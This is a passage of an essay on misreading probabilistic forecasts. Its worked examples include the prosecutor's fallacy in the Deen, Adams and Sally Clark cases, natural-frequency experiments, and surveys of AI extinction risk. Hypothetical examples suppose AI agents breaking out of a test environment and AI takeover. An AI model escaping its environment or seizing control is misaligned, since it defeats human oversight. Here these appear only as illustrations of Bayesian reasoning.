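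The new climate scenarios are harder to misread. They have plain names such as "high" and "medium", and their designers have dropped baselines without climate policy (Hausfather 2026, *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*). The medium scenario continues the policies of 2025, and the designers warn that even this is not a "most likely" future. AI forecasters could likewise use today's precautions as their baseline rather than assuming none.

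### Warnings that make their own condition false

Report 9 and RCP8.5 both described what would happen if people failed to act. When people act on such a warning, the disaster may never come. Anyone who has forgotten that the warning was conditional then sees a failed prediction, although the warning may have helped prevent the disaster.

An invented example shows why the outcome is such poor evidence. If a warning is sound, the chance of disaster is 80% without action and 10% with it. If the warning is baseless, the chance is 10% either way. A government acts, and no disaster follows. A sound warning gave this result a probability of 90%, and so did a baseless one, so someone who thought the two equally likely beforehand should still think so. But a person who has forgotten about the action will believe that a sound warning gave the result a probability of only 20%, and will conclude that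 the chance the warning was sound is now:

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.9) = 0.18

That person's trust in the warning has fallen from 50% to 18% because of an outcome that should not have changed it at all.

The same reasoning can protect bad forecasts. Anyone whose predicted disaster doesn't happen can say that it would have happened if nobody had listened, so the excuse needs evidence that people acted and that their actions could have made that much difference. For Report 9, there is strong evidence that people acted, and data from the epidemic itself could be used to check some of the report's assumptions, such as the death rate among infected people. For RCP8.5, the excuse works only in part, since action explains at most 0.7°C of the 1.7°C.

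AI forecasts are most open to this misunderstanding when they state a condition. For example, the AI 2027 team's latest forecast is that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. If companies do slow down and no such system appears, critics will probably say the team was wrong about 2027 again, even though the forecast won't have been tested.

By contrast, an overall estimate such as Ord's one in ten already allows for what people will do to reduce the risk, so he couldn't explain away a good outcome by pointing to their efforts. He wouldn't need to, because he thinks there is a 90% chance that AI will not cause an existential catastrophe within the century. If a sceptic put the risk at 1%, a hundred years without a catastrophe would favour the sceptic's estimate over Ord's by only 99 to 90, which is hardly any evidence.

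Forecasters' intermediate predictions can be tested much sooner, as when the AI 2027 team compared its scenario with the events of 2025. Those results are evidence about how fast AI is improving, but much weaker evidence about whether people will be able to control it, the question on which Ord and the sceptic are most likely to disagree.

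## The prosecutor's fallacy in court, and whether it occurs with AI forecasts

People who repeated the figures from Report 9 and RCP8.5 left out the conditions those figures depended on. Courts have more experience with a different error, the transposed conditional, which swaps the two halves of a conditional probability instead of leaving one out.

Suppose a criminal leaves DNA at a crime scene in a region with 10 million possible suspects. One person in a million has that DNA profile, and the police find a man who does. The prosecutor tells the jury there is only a one in a million chance that he is innocent. But about 10 innocent people in the region also have the profile, so about 11 people could have left the DNA. If the jury knows nothing else about the man, the chance that he is guilty is about 1 in 11, or 9%.

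The probability that an innocent person would match, P(match|innocent), is one in a million. The prosecutor committed the prosecutor's fallacy by presenting this figure as the probability that a matching person is innocent, P(innocent|match), which is actually 10 in 11.

### Weighing a match with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the same answer and shows how to include other evidence. It follows from the fact that P(guilty|match) equals P(guilty) × P(match|guilty) / P(match). Writing the same formula for innocence and dividing one by the other cancels P(match) and leaves:

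P(guilty|match) / P(innocent|match) = [P(guilty) / P(innocent)] × [P(match|guilty) / P(match|innocent)]

The left side is the odds of guilt after the jury learns of the match, and the first bracket is the odds beforehand. The second bracket is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence is if the suspect is guilty than if he is innocent. Here the odds start at 1 to 10 million. The criminal is certain to match, so the likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.000001, or one million. Multiplying the two gives odds of 1 to 10, which is a probability of 1 in 11.

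If other evidence had already made the man as likely to be guilty as innocent, the same match would raise the odds of guilt to a million to one, and the prosecutor's statement would be almost exactly right. The fallacy is most misleading when there is little other evidence.

A defence lawyer can make the opposite mistake by arguing that the match is worthless because ten other people have the profile. The match leaves considerable doubt, but it raises the probability of guilt from one in 10 million to one in 11.

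### How often people make these mistakes

In *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials*, Thompson and Schumann (1987) named both errors, calling the second the defense attorney's fallacy. One of them had met an experienced prosecutor who reasoned that if 10% of people shared the blood type of the defendant and the criminal, the defendant was 90% likely to be guilty. If the defendant's guilt had seemed 20% likely before the blood evidence, the correct probability would be 71%. Defence lawyers have also committed the prosecutor's fallacy to argue for innocence, according to *The Prosecutor’s Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025).

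In their first experiment, 144 undergraduates read about a man in a ski mask who robbed a liquor store. They estimated the probability that a suspect was guilty, then learned that his hair was indistinguishable from a hair in the mask. Half read that there was "only a two percent chance" of such a match if he were innocent. The others read that 2% of people have such hair, or about 20,000 in a city of a million.

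| Wording of the 2% | Prosecutor's fallacy | Defense attorney's fallacy | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a match if innocent | 16 of 72 (22%) | 6 (8%) | 50 (69%) |
| Share and number of people | 3 of 72 (4%) | 12 (17%) | 57 (79%) |

Thompson and Schumann counted a student as committing the prosecutor's fallacy if the final estimate was exactly 98%, and the opposite fallacy if the hair evidence didn't change the student's estimate. The wording clearly affected how many students committed the prosecutor's fallacy, but chance could explain the difference for the opposite fallacy.

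The number of students who answered 98% is only a rough measure of how many committed the fallacy. A student who thought guilt and innocence equally likely before the hair evidence would get 98% by correct reasoning. A student who ignored the earlier evidence and treated the two as equally likely would also get 98%, but through a different mistake. The count also leaves out anyone who transposed the probabilities but cautiously answered 95%.

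Most students gave the match too little weight. Their average estimate rose from 25% to 63%, but applying Bayes' rule to each student's starting estimate gave an average of 93%.

The students in the second experiment were even more cautious. All 73 read about a detective who thinks a suspect is 10% likely to be the killer, then learns that the suspect has the killer's blood type, which is found in one person in 100. They also read an argument for each fallacy. Twenty-one accepted the prosecutor's reasoning, 50 accepted the defence's, and only 16 saw that both were wrong. The detective's estimate should have risen to 92%, but the students' average answer was 28%. Only three students ever gave 99%, the answer the prosecutor's fallacy would produce, and 48 left the estimate at 10% at some point.

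The participants were students who read short summaries for course credit, while real jurors hear weeks of evidence and discuss it. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that people who hear a startling statistic will always give it too much weight.

Psychologists have found similar confusion in problems unrelated to crime. People asked to estimate the probability of a hypothesis given some evidence often answer with the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis. Psychologists call this the inverse fallacy.

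### From the witness to the jury

In December 1993, in *Regina v Deen*, the English Court of Appeal overturned Andrew Deen's conviction, partly because prosecution witnesses had presented the DNA evidence misleadingly. Balding (1997) explains in *Probable cause?* that they had confused a one in three million chance of observing the DNA evidence if Deen was innocent with a one in three million chance that he was innocent, given that evidence.

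Other people can also introduce the mistake when they restate an expert's evidence. LEAP Legal Software describes a 2002 appeal in New South Wales in a case where DNA evidence was used to identify some bones. The evidence contained a likelihood ratio, "660,000 times more likely", but the trial judge directed the jury as if this meant a 660,000 to one chance that the bones belonged to the deceased. The appeal court quashed the conviction and ordered a new trial. The judge had changed the meaning of correct information by paraphrasing it briefly, as a journalist can do with an accurate press release.

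English judges tried two remedies. In *Regina v Doheny, Adams* (1996), the Court of Appeal recommended telling jurors how many people could have left the stain, for example "only about four or five males" in the area, and that the defendant was one of them. The jury would then use the other evidence to decide whether he left it. The court pointed out that a match means little if the defendant has a convincing alibi placing him at the other end of England, and a great deal if he was near the scene.

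The other remedy was to teach jurors Bayes' rule. Only DNA linked Denis Adams, a different defendant, to a sexual assault. The victim said he didn't resemble her attacker, and he had an alibi. The prosecution put the likelihood ratio for the DNA at 200 million, while the defence suggested it might be as low as two million. After allowing for the number of men in the area and the evidence in his favour, the defence argued that the final odds of guilt could be as low as 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. At his retrial the jurors received calculators and a form for entering their own probabilities. They convicted him, and a second appeal was pending when Balding wrote. The Court of Appeal had objected after the first trial that jurors use common sense and knowledge of the world, not formulas.

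### Two errors in the Sally Clark case

Sally Clark, an English solicitor, lost two baby sons, in 1996 and 1998. In 1999 a jury convicted her of murdering both. The paediatrician Roy Meadow testified that in a family like hers, the chance of a baby dying of sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS), a death that doctors cannot explain, was 1 in 8,543. He multiplied this figure by itself to get 1 in 73 million for two such deaths. He compared this to backing an 80 to 1 winner of the Grand National horse race four years running.

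The multiplication is valid only if one SIDS death in a family doesn't make another more likely. The Royal Statistical Society's *Letter from the President to the Lord Chancellor* (2002) called the result invalid because unknown genetic or environmental factors could put both babies at risk. If a first death raised the chance of a second to 1 in 100 (an invented figure), the probability of both would be about 1 in 850,000. Leaving the second probability unchanged after a first death is the same failure to update that Yudkowsky criticised in forecasts of Trump's nomination.

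The 1 in 8,543 figure was also uncertain. In *Statement of Professor A. P. Dawid*, written for Clark's appeal, the statistician Philip Dawid estimated that it might rest on as few as four SIDS deaths among families like hers. He calculated that the true rate could easily be three times as high, which would change 1 in 73 million to about 1 in 9 million even if multiplying were legitimate. He concluded that it would be hard to rule out 1 in a million.

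Some newspapers reported that 1 in 73 million was the chance that the deaths were accidental, which transposes the conditional. Correcting the number would not have fixed this error. Two SIDS deaths in one family are very rare, but so are two murders. Of the 649,489 babies born in England and Wales in 1996, 14 were murdered in their first year. Dawid squared that rate, as Meadow had squared the SIDS rate, and got about 1 in 2 billion, which by the same logic would rule out murder.

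The probability of murder depends on how the two explanations compare. Dawid illustrated this with made-up figures for 150 million families like Clark's. If double SIDS deaths happen in 1 family in 5 million and double murders in 1 in 15 million, 30 families would lose two babies to SIDS and 10 would lose two to murder. Before any other evidence, the probability of murder is therefore 10 in 40, or 25%. He then supposed that the medical findings were five times as probable if the babies had been murdered. That would raise the odds of murder from 1:3 to 5:3, a probability of 62.5%, which is far from proof.

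The study Meadow was quoting contained caveats that might have limited the damage. According to the Court of Appeal's *Clark, R v* (2003), the jury saw a table from the study without the accompanying text. That text explained that the figures were meant to help direct health care to families at higher risk, and that they left out other factors that run in families. It also said it would be wrong to assume that a second death was always due to maltreatment. Meadow mentioned none of this, though one of the study's editors pointed out the caveats as a defence witness, and the judge warned the jury about statistics.

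The study's wording is partly to blame. As Dawid points out, it gave 1 in 8,543 as the lowest risk to a later child in a family that had already lost one to SIDS, and mentioned the other family factors only in the next sentence. A reader who missed that sentence could understandably have multiplied the risks.

Clark's first appeal failed in 2000. The judges accepted that the 1 in 73 million figure was no help in deciding whether the deaths were natural, but thought the other evidence was overwhelming. A second appeal succeeded in January 2003, mainly because a pathologist had not disclosed laboratory results suggesting that an infection might have killed her younger son. The judges added that the statistics would probably have been sufficient grounds on their own if the lawyers had argued the point fully. Even these judges misdescribed the statistical error, writing that Meadow's figure "grossly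 overstates the chance" of two natural deaths when it understated that chance.

### What forensic experts have to state

The forensic scientist Ian Evett argued in 1995 that a probability means little without some indication of the information and assumptions behind it. *Avoiding the Transposed Conditional* (Evett, 1995) illustrates the fallacy with the example that a cow certainly has four legs, but an animal with four legs is not certainly a cow. Evett warned that lawyers and judges often ask questions in transposed form. A witness who simply answers "yes" can endorse a claim they would never have written down.

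The *Guideline for Evaluative Reporting in Forensic Science* (2015), from the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI), turns similar advice into rules. Experts must compare at least two competing propositions, usually the prosecution's account and the defence's. They must report the probability of their findings under each proposition, and never the probability that a proposition is true. If they cannot formulate an alternative, they must state that they are not assessing the value of the findings.

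Reports should also list the background information the expert relied on and warn that the conclusions may need review if that information changes. For example, if two fibres from a suspect's jacket are found on a victim, their significance depends on what the expert assumed about the alleged assault. They might seem incriminating, but they could count in the suspect's favour if the assault should have left dozens.

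The guideline includes a sample scale for expressing likelihood ratios in words, from "weak support" for ratios between 2 and 10 to "extremely strong support" above a million. These words describe how strongly the evidence supports a conclusion, not how likely the conclusion is. In the example with 10 million suspects, a likelihood ratio of a million would count as very strong support, but the suspect would probably still be innocent.

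In England and Wales, the Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026) advises experts to include a standard warning against the prosecutor's fallacy, explaining that stronger support for one proposition does not mean it "is more likely to be true than the other". Experience with press releases suggests that a lawyer's summary may leave the warning out, but the other side can still quote it.

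AI forecasters can't adopt the whole system, because a forensic expert leaves the probability of guilt to the jury, whereas a p(doom) is the forecaster's own conclusion after weighing all the evidence. The duty to state propositions and assumptions still applies to them. So does ENFSI's rule that experts may use personal judgement if they express it as a number and can show the knowledge behind it. A forecaster who gives only a percentage hasn't shown that knowledge.

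### Do people transpose AI forecasts?

When people get conditional AI estimates wrong, they usually drop the condition, as Lester Holt did when he left out the assumption that high-level machine intelligence will exist. The errors in reports of Hubinger's post and Christiano's list were mostly changes to the date, event or figure. None of these errors swaps the two halves of a conditional.

One reason is that forecasters usually publish the probabilities most readers want, either the overall probability of catastrophe or its probability if someone builds powerful AI. A forensic expert can usually provide only P(match|innocent), while the jury wants P(innocent|match), so people are tempted to swap the two in almost every case with a statistical match. To make the same mistake with an AI forecast, someone would have to start with the catastrophe and ask how it came about.

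For example, a researcher might say, "If AI destroys us, it will almost certainly be through superintelligence," and a listener might hear, "If we build superintelligence, it will almost certainly destroy us." The researcher has only identified the most likely cause of such a catastrophe, and might still think that superintelligence would probably be safe.

Hubinger's actual remarks could lead a reader to make this mistake. He worries about AI that improves itself, not about existing models, so a reader can reasonably infer that if AI does kill everyone, he expects self-improving AI to be responsible. That does not mean he expects self-improving AI to kill everyone, and his posts give no probability that it will.

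The size of the error depends on how common the two events are. For any events A and C:

P(A|C) / P(C|A) = P(A) / P(C)

In the invented example with 1,000 futures, this ratio is 400/106, so transposing the conditional overstated the danger almost fourfold. The error is much smaller with Christiano's 2023 list, where the probabilities are 22% for an AI takeover, 20% for the death of most humans and 11% for such deaths because of a takeover. The chance that most humans die if there is a takeover is then 11/22, or 50%, and the chance that a takeover is the cause if most humans die is 11/20, or 55%. Swapping the two would still be a fallacy, but it would misstate his view by only five percentage points.

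It can be hard to tell a transposed conditional from a dropped condition. Ord estimates that in the next 100 years there is a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe and a one in ten chance of one caused by AI. Together, these estimates imply that if an existential catastrophe happens, there is about a 60% chance that AI causes it. A reader who shortens this to "a 60% chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe" has dropped the condition and made Ord's one-in-ten estimate six times as high. If the reader instead says "if we build advanced AI, there is a 60% chance of catastrophe", they have transposed the conditional. Ord's two figures aren't enough to correct this statement, because they don't include the probability that anyone builds advanced AI.

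It matters which error a critic names, because the two are corrected differently. Anyone with the original sentence can restore a dropped condition. The prosecutor's fallacy confuses P(A|C) with P(C|A), and working out one from the other requires the overall probabilities of both events. If critics called every misquoted AI forecast a prosecutor's fallacy, people would look for base rates when they need only the rest of the sentence.

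The closest parallel with the courtroom comes earlier, when people use evidence about an AI system to judge whether it is dangerous. In another hypothetical example, a safety test catches 95% of dangerous models and passes every safe one. A new model passes, and the company announces that there is only a 5% chance that it is dangerous. But 5% is the probability that a dangerous model would pass. If 90 of every 100 models like this one are dangerous, an average of 4.5 of those will pass, along with all 10 safe ones. A model that passes therefore has a 4.5/14.5, or 31%, chance of being dangerous. The company has committed the prosecutor's fallacy, but here the error makes the model seem safer than it is.

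The opposite fallacy is just as easy to construct. Suppose someone puts the chance that companies will lose control of AI at 10%, then learns that AI agents have broken out of a test environment. If such an incident is four times as likely in a world where companies will lose control as in one where they won't, the odds rise from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of about 31%. A sceptic would be wrong to dismiss the incident as evidence just because escapes also happen in worlds where companies stay in control.

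We can't infer from Thompson and Schumann's percentages how common either mistake is with AI, because their students were judging suspects. Researchers could test this directly by giving people a statement about the likely cause of an AI catastrophe, then asking how probable a catastrophe would be if that cause occurred. A second group would need to answer the same question without seeing the statement, since some people will give a high probability simply because they think AI is dangerous.

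## Percentages or frequencies: the experiments

English judges recommended telling jurors how many men in an area could have left a stain, instead of giving them a probability. Psychologists call such counts natural frequencies if they all come from one population, as in "18 of the 67 flagged". Experiments show that natural frequencies help people work out conditional probabilities, so they might also help readers understand AI forecasts. Natural frequencies are harder to apply to human extinction because it can happen only once.

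### One test result in two formats

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of AI systems are dangerous. A safety test flags 90% of the dangerous systems and 5% of the safe ones. If the test flags a new system, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it is dangerous:

P(dangerous|flagged) = (0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 0.018 / 0.067 ≈ 0.27

If 20 of 1,000 systems are dangerous, the test flags 18 of those 20 and 49 of the other 980. Of the 67 systems it flags, 18 are dangerous, or about 27%.

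| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Safe | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The 90% and the 27% describe the same 18 systems, first as a share of the 20 dangerous ones and then as a share of the 67 flagged ones. Neither percentage shows which group it refers to, so a writer can easily transpose the conditional and attach the 90% to the flagged systems. The frequency "18 of the 67 flagged" includes the group, so a writer would have to change 67 to 20 to make the same mistake.

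Counts lose this advantage if they come from different populations. Someone who reads that the test flags 90 of every 100 dangerous systems and 5 of every 100 safe ones might add the two and conclude that 90 of 95 flagged systems are dangerous. That answer, 95%, ignores the base rate, which is 49 safe systems for every dangerous one.

### Why most people still get it wrong

Psychologists had concluded from people's poor answers to such problems that the mind cannot reliably combine base rates with new evidence. In *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) objected that nobody can judge this without considering how the information is presented. With natural frequencies, the calculation needs only one addition and one division, because the counts already include the base rate. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) later reported that when they gave doctors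 four diagnostic problems as counts, 46% of the answers were right, and that counts helped with every problem.

Other studies found much lower success rates. *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016) combined twenty years of research. On average, 4% of participants solved the problems with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies, so most people failed with either format, according to *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018).

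To find out why, Weber and colleagues asked 180 students at the University of Regensburg to solve two problems, one stated in probabilities and the other in counts, and to write down every step. In one of the problems, 10 of 100,000 people are addicted to heroin. All 10 have fresh needle marks, as do 190 people who are not addicted, so 10 of the 200 people with needle marks, or 5%, are addicted.

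In 49% of the problems stated in counts, students converted the counts into probabilities before calculating. They made the opposite conversion in only 18% of the problems stated in probabilities.

| Problem stated in | Student calculated with | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Counts | Counts | 61% |
| Probabilities | Counts | 53% |
| Probabilities | Probabilities | 13% |
| Counts | Probabilities | 9% |

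Weber and colleagues blame habit. German schools teach students to solve such problems with probabilities, and people who have practised a complicated method often keep using it when a simpler one would work. Some students may also have thought that counting was not proper mathematics.

The students chose their own method, so the table doesn't prove that counting caused the better results. Better mathematicians don't seem to have preferred counts. Students training to teach at academic secondary schools solved 50% of the problems, compared with 21% for the rest, yet they used counts about equally often (32% and 35%). But students who already saw how to solve a particular problem may have been more likely to count.

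Even simple arithmetic is too hard for some people. *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving*, a review of this research, cites evidence that performance drops sharply once a problem needs more than one calculation. In *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, Chapman and Liu (2009) gave problems to 342 college students and found that counts mainly helped those who were already good with numbers, which is a serious limitation for a format meant to help the general public.

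Training people to translate conditional probabilities into natural frequencies can make a large difference, but newspaper readers won't have had that training. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* describes 160 gynaecologists who had to infer the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram had breast cancer. Only 21% got it right from conditional probabilities, but 87% did after the training.

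A reporter can spare readers the calculation by printing "18 of the 67 flagged systems are dangerous". But the experiments measured whether people could work out such an answer, not whether they would repeat it accurately, so they give no direct evidence that a second article or a headline would keep the "67 flagged".

### A 30% chance of rain

A percentage can also confuse people even when they have nothing to calculate. *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues, 2005) describes a psychiatrist who told patients that Prozac, an antidepressant, carried a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. The psychiatrist meant that three to five of every ten patients would have one, but many patients thought that something would go wrong in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters. Neither side noticed that they were using different reference classes until the psychiatrist began describing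 the risk in terms of people.

The researchers then tested a more familiar percentage, asking 750 people in public places in five cities in 2002 what "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" means. Participants chose among rain in 30% of the region, rain for 30% of the time, and rain on 30% of the days like tomorrow. Meteorologists mean the last. When conditions are like today's, at least a little rain falls the next day in three cases out of ten.

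About two-thirds of New Yorkers chose the meteorologists' meaning, but only a fifth to a third of people in Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens did. The most common answer in all four European cities was that it would rain for 30% of the time. Some people gave their own interpretations, for example that three out of ten meteorologists expected rain.

AI forecasts have caused the same two confusions as rain forecasts. Decrypt reported a 5% probability of catastrophe as the share of researchers who saw a danger, just as some people take the chance of rain to be the share of meteorologists who expect it. Nicholas Thompson asked Hinton whether the tiger would eat everyone in the room or 20% of them, which raised the same ambiguity as whether a chance of rain means rain in part of a region.

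People can see a number for years without learning what it means. American media had used rain probabilities since 1965 and Dutch media since 1975, while Greek media didn't use them. New York had the best results, but otherwise longer use didn't go with better understanding. The Dutch weather service had added to the confusion with a guide that explained the percentages partly as the forecaster's certainty and partly as how many regions would get rain.

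The study probably exaggerates the confusion. "It will rain on 30% of the days like tomorrow" is an odd way to describe a single day, and one person in Milan called a percentage of days "most absurd". When asked to explain the forecast in their own words, many people restated it, for example as "a 3 in 10 chance". Some people who rejected the official definition may have understood the forecast well.

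The misreadings also had little effect on what people said they would do. Those who chose the meteorologists' meaning would take an umbrella when the chance of rain reached 56% on average, compared with 54% for those who thought the percentage referred to time and 51% for those who thought it referred to the region. A similar mistake about AI would matter more. Someone who took a 10% chance of extinction to mean that 10% of people will die would expect about 800 million deaths and humanity's survival, when it actually means that probably nobody will die in this way but everyone might.

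### Counts can change how alarming a risk sounds

Replacing a percentage with a count can change people's reactions even when both are clear. In *Violence risk assessment and risk communication*, Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) found that people saw a patient as much more dangerous when the risk of violence was "2 out of 10" than when it was "20%". *Communicating Violence Risk* reports that clinicians were also more likely to keep a patient in hospital if they read "20 out of 100 patients" instead of "20% likely".

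Slovic and colleagues think that counts bring more frightening images to mind, because twenty violent patients are easier to picture than a 20% tendency towards violence. If so, "10 of 100 worlds end in extinction" may frighten people more than "a 10% chance of extinction". That wouldn't make the count misleading. The experiment doesn't show which reaction suits the risk, and the percentage could be making people too calm.

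Experts who testify about a defendant's risk of violence also have to choose between percentages and frequencies. Palo Alto University's *Fairness, objectivity, and probability*, a summary of a 2019 study, advises them to present the risk in several formats so that jurors don't overestimate it. An AI forecaster could also write "10%, or one chance in ten", although a headline writer would probably keep only one of the two.

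The size of the numbers used to state a risk also affects how serious it seems. In a 1997 experiment by the psychologist Kimihiko Yamagishi, people rated cancer as riskier when they read that it kills 1,286 out of 10,000 people than when they read that it kills 24.14 out of 100, even though the second death rate is almost twice as high. A writer could therefore play down a 10% risk by calling it "one in ten", or make it sound worse by calling it "1,000 of 10,000 possible futures".

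The same effect can distort comparisons. Ord estimates the risk at one in ten for AI and one in 30 for engineered pandemics, so the smaller risk has the larger denominator. With a common denominator, the estimates become about 100 and 33 in 1,000, which makes it obvious that his estimate for AI is three times as high.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The format can also affect the estimates people give. The best evidence comes from a survey that accompanied the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the tournament's wide disagreements as a reason not to use such forecasts in policy. Bridget Williams counts 169 participants, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, who forecast dangers from nuclear weapons and disease as well as AI.

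The organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates. The table gives each group's median probability of human extinction by 2100.

| Group | Extinction caused by AI | Extinction from any cause |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 1% |
| Experts | 3% (AI experts) | 6% (experts in all fields) |
| Public, answering in percentages | 2% | 5% |
| Public, answering "1 in X" after seeing examples | 1 in 30 million | 1 in 15 million |

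The median depends on which experts a writer counts. According to Shendruk, specialists in general existential risk gave a median estimate of 4.75% for extinction caused by AI, compared with 3% among AI experts. Grilo (2024) found in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* that seven of 163 forecasters put the risk from AI at exactly zero.

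The table's two columns are easy to mix up. In the podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the tournament organiser, at one point recalls the AI extinction figures as 6% for AI experts and 1% for superforecasters. Those were the final medians for extinction from any cause. He prefaces them with "I think" and gives the correct AI figures elsewhere in the interview, but anyone quoting only that passage would double the experts' estimate of extinction risk from AI.

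During the tournament, the AI experts' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI fell from 6% to 3%, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from 12 times. Some of the change may be due to who dropped out. According to a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, 51% of experts and 19% of superforecasters did.

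A follow-up project suggests that much of the disagreement is about timing. It brought together 22 people, some very worried about AI and some sceptical. The worried group put the risk by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. Over the next 1,000 years, the worried group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%. The longer question also covered a broader set of disasters, including the loss of at least half the population together with a large fall in wellbeing, so the extra time doesn't explain the whole increase. Still, a reporter who wrote that the sceptics think AI is safe would misrepresent their long-term view.

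### Two percent or one in 30 million

The public's median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI was at first 2%, between the superforecasters' median and the AI experts'. The organisers then showed the same people the probabilities of some other events, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2) and death by lightning (1 in 300,000), and asked for the risk again, this time as "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower than 2%.

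These people can't have firmly believed that the risk was 2%, or that it was 1 in 30 million. Many probably thought that extinction was very unlikely and looked for a number that sounded small, which might be 1 or 2 on a scale from 0 to 100, or one in several million in a list that includes lightning strikes. Rodriguez and Harris quote Karger's suggestion that Lina Khan's supposedly optimistic 15% reflects the same difficulty with low probabilities.

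This very large difference can't be attributed to the format alone, because the organisers added the examples at the same time. In later work they removed the lowest example from the list and found that several people were choosing whichever example was lowest. Those people may have been copying a number, or using it to mean that the risk was as small as possible.

A comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement proposes a better test. One group would see very unlikely events as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning, and another would see fairly common events as odds, such as 1 in 6 for rolling a five. If the first group still gave much lower answers, the examples would be causing the difference. By adding groups for the two remaining combinations, researchers could measure the effects of format and examples separately.

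Experts may be less easily swayed. An employee of the institute argued in the same discussion that most experts already had views on these risks, and that superforecasters are used to thinking in probabilities. That is plausible, but Karger said in 2024 that the institute had not yet repeated the experiment with either group. Even an effect a thousand times weaker than the public's would cut an estimate by a factor of 600, so the effect could matter a great deal for the surveys of AI researchers, who also answered in percentages.

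Counts also don't always push people in the same direction. Slovic's clinicians, who were given a risk to react to, reacted more strongly to "20 out of 100", while the public, who had to produce their own number, gave far lower estimates in the "1 in X" format. A journalist who changes "2%" to "1 in 50" may therefore alter how readers feel about the estimate, but the survey is no evidence that they will see it as one in millions.

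### Counting possible futures

A forecaster who gives AI a 10% chance of causing extinction could write that it does so in 10 of 100 possible futures. A young woman in Athens described a 30% chance of rain in the same way: "If we had 100 lives, it would rain in 30 of these tomorrow." This wording makes it clear that the 10% is a share of possible futures, not of humanity or of researchers. It can also include a condition, as in the earlier example where 100 of the 400 futures with superintelligence ended in catastrophe.

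But the 100 futures exist only in the forecaster's imagination, so nobody can count how many end in extinction. "10 of 100" therefore has no more evidence behind it than "10%", even though it looks more like data. Counting is possible when the reference class is real. A meteorologist can look up every day on which she forecast a 30% chance of rain and check whether it rained on about 30% of them, and engineers could examine 67 flagged AI systems and find out how many are dangerous.

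Imaginary cases still work for arithmetic. Weber and colleagues treat expected counts as natural frequencies too, and their students did better with counts from made-up populations. This result supports using imagined futures to show how a forecaster combined several probabilities, such as the chance that superintelligence arrives and the chance of catastrophe if it does. It also supports publishing real counts from safety tests, where confusing "18 of 20" with "18 of 67" would badly mislead people.

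The case for rewriting a single 10% as "10 of 100 possible futures" is much weaker. Readers have nothing to calculate, so the experiments on Bayes' rule don't apply, and the change may make the forecast more frightening. The rain study shows that people need to know what a percentage refers to, but it didn't test whether describing imaginary futures helps. "A 10% chance that AI kills every human by 2036" already makes clear what the 10% refers to, and readers won't mistake it for a count of past events.

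## Rules for reporting an AI risk forecast

"A 10% chance that AI kills every human by 2036" gives an event and a deadline, but readers still can't tell what the forecaster assumes or how much evidence there is. Climate scientists and intelligence analysts face the same problem when they advise governments, and both follow written rules for expressing uncertainty. Psychologists have tested how well readers understand the climate scientists' wording.

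### Likelihood and confidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for the world's governments, ties certain words to ranges of probability. Its *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines "likely" as 66–100%, "very likely" as 90–100% and "very unlikely" as 0–10%.

IPCC authors also rate their confidence in a finding, from "very low" to "very high", based on the quality of the evidence and how much experts agree. Confidence is separate from probability, so IPCC guidance tells them not to write "about as likely as not" when they mean they don't know.

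Under the IPCC's rule, authors should give an event a probability only if their confidence is high or very high. If scientists don't understand well what determines the outcome, authors should describe the evidence and the level of agreement instead. The IPCC would therefore give no probability for human extinction caused by AI, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's case against using such numbers in policy. But the rule is for findings that the IPCC adopts as its own, so it doesn't apply to a journalist who only reports what Hubinger believes.

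Two of the IPCC's other rules suit AI forecasts better. The IPCC asks authors to state their assumptions and, when one finding depends on another, to assess the two separately. Christiano's warning about superintelligence would then become two judgements: how likely companies are to build it without better alignment, and how likely people are to lose control of it if that happens. Mastrandrea and colleagues recommend separate assessments particularly when a severe outcome is nearly certain to follow from a cause that may itself be unlikely.

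US intelligence analysts work under Intelligence Community Directive 203, which also separates likelihood from confidence and tells analysts not to combine the two in one sentence. Its scale differs from the IPCC's, with "likely" meaning 55–80% and "very unlikely" meaning 5–20%. An analyst could therefore report someone's 12% estimate for human extinction as "very unlikely", which would follow the directive but mislead almost every reader. AI forecasters who have a number in mind should state it.

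### What readers make of the words

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked 223 volunteers to read 13 sentences based on an IPCC report. For each sentence, the volunteers gave their best guess at the intended probability, and the lowest and highest values that could have been meant. Some saw only the sentences, and others could open the IPCC's table of definitions with a click.

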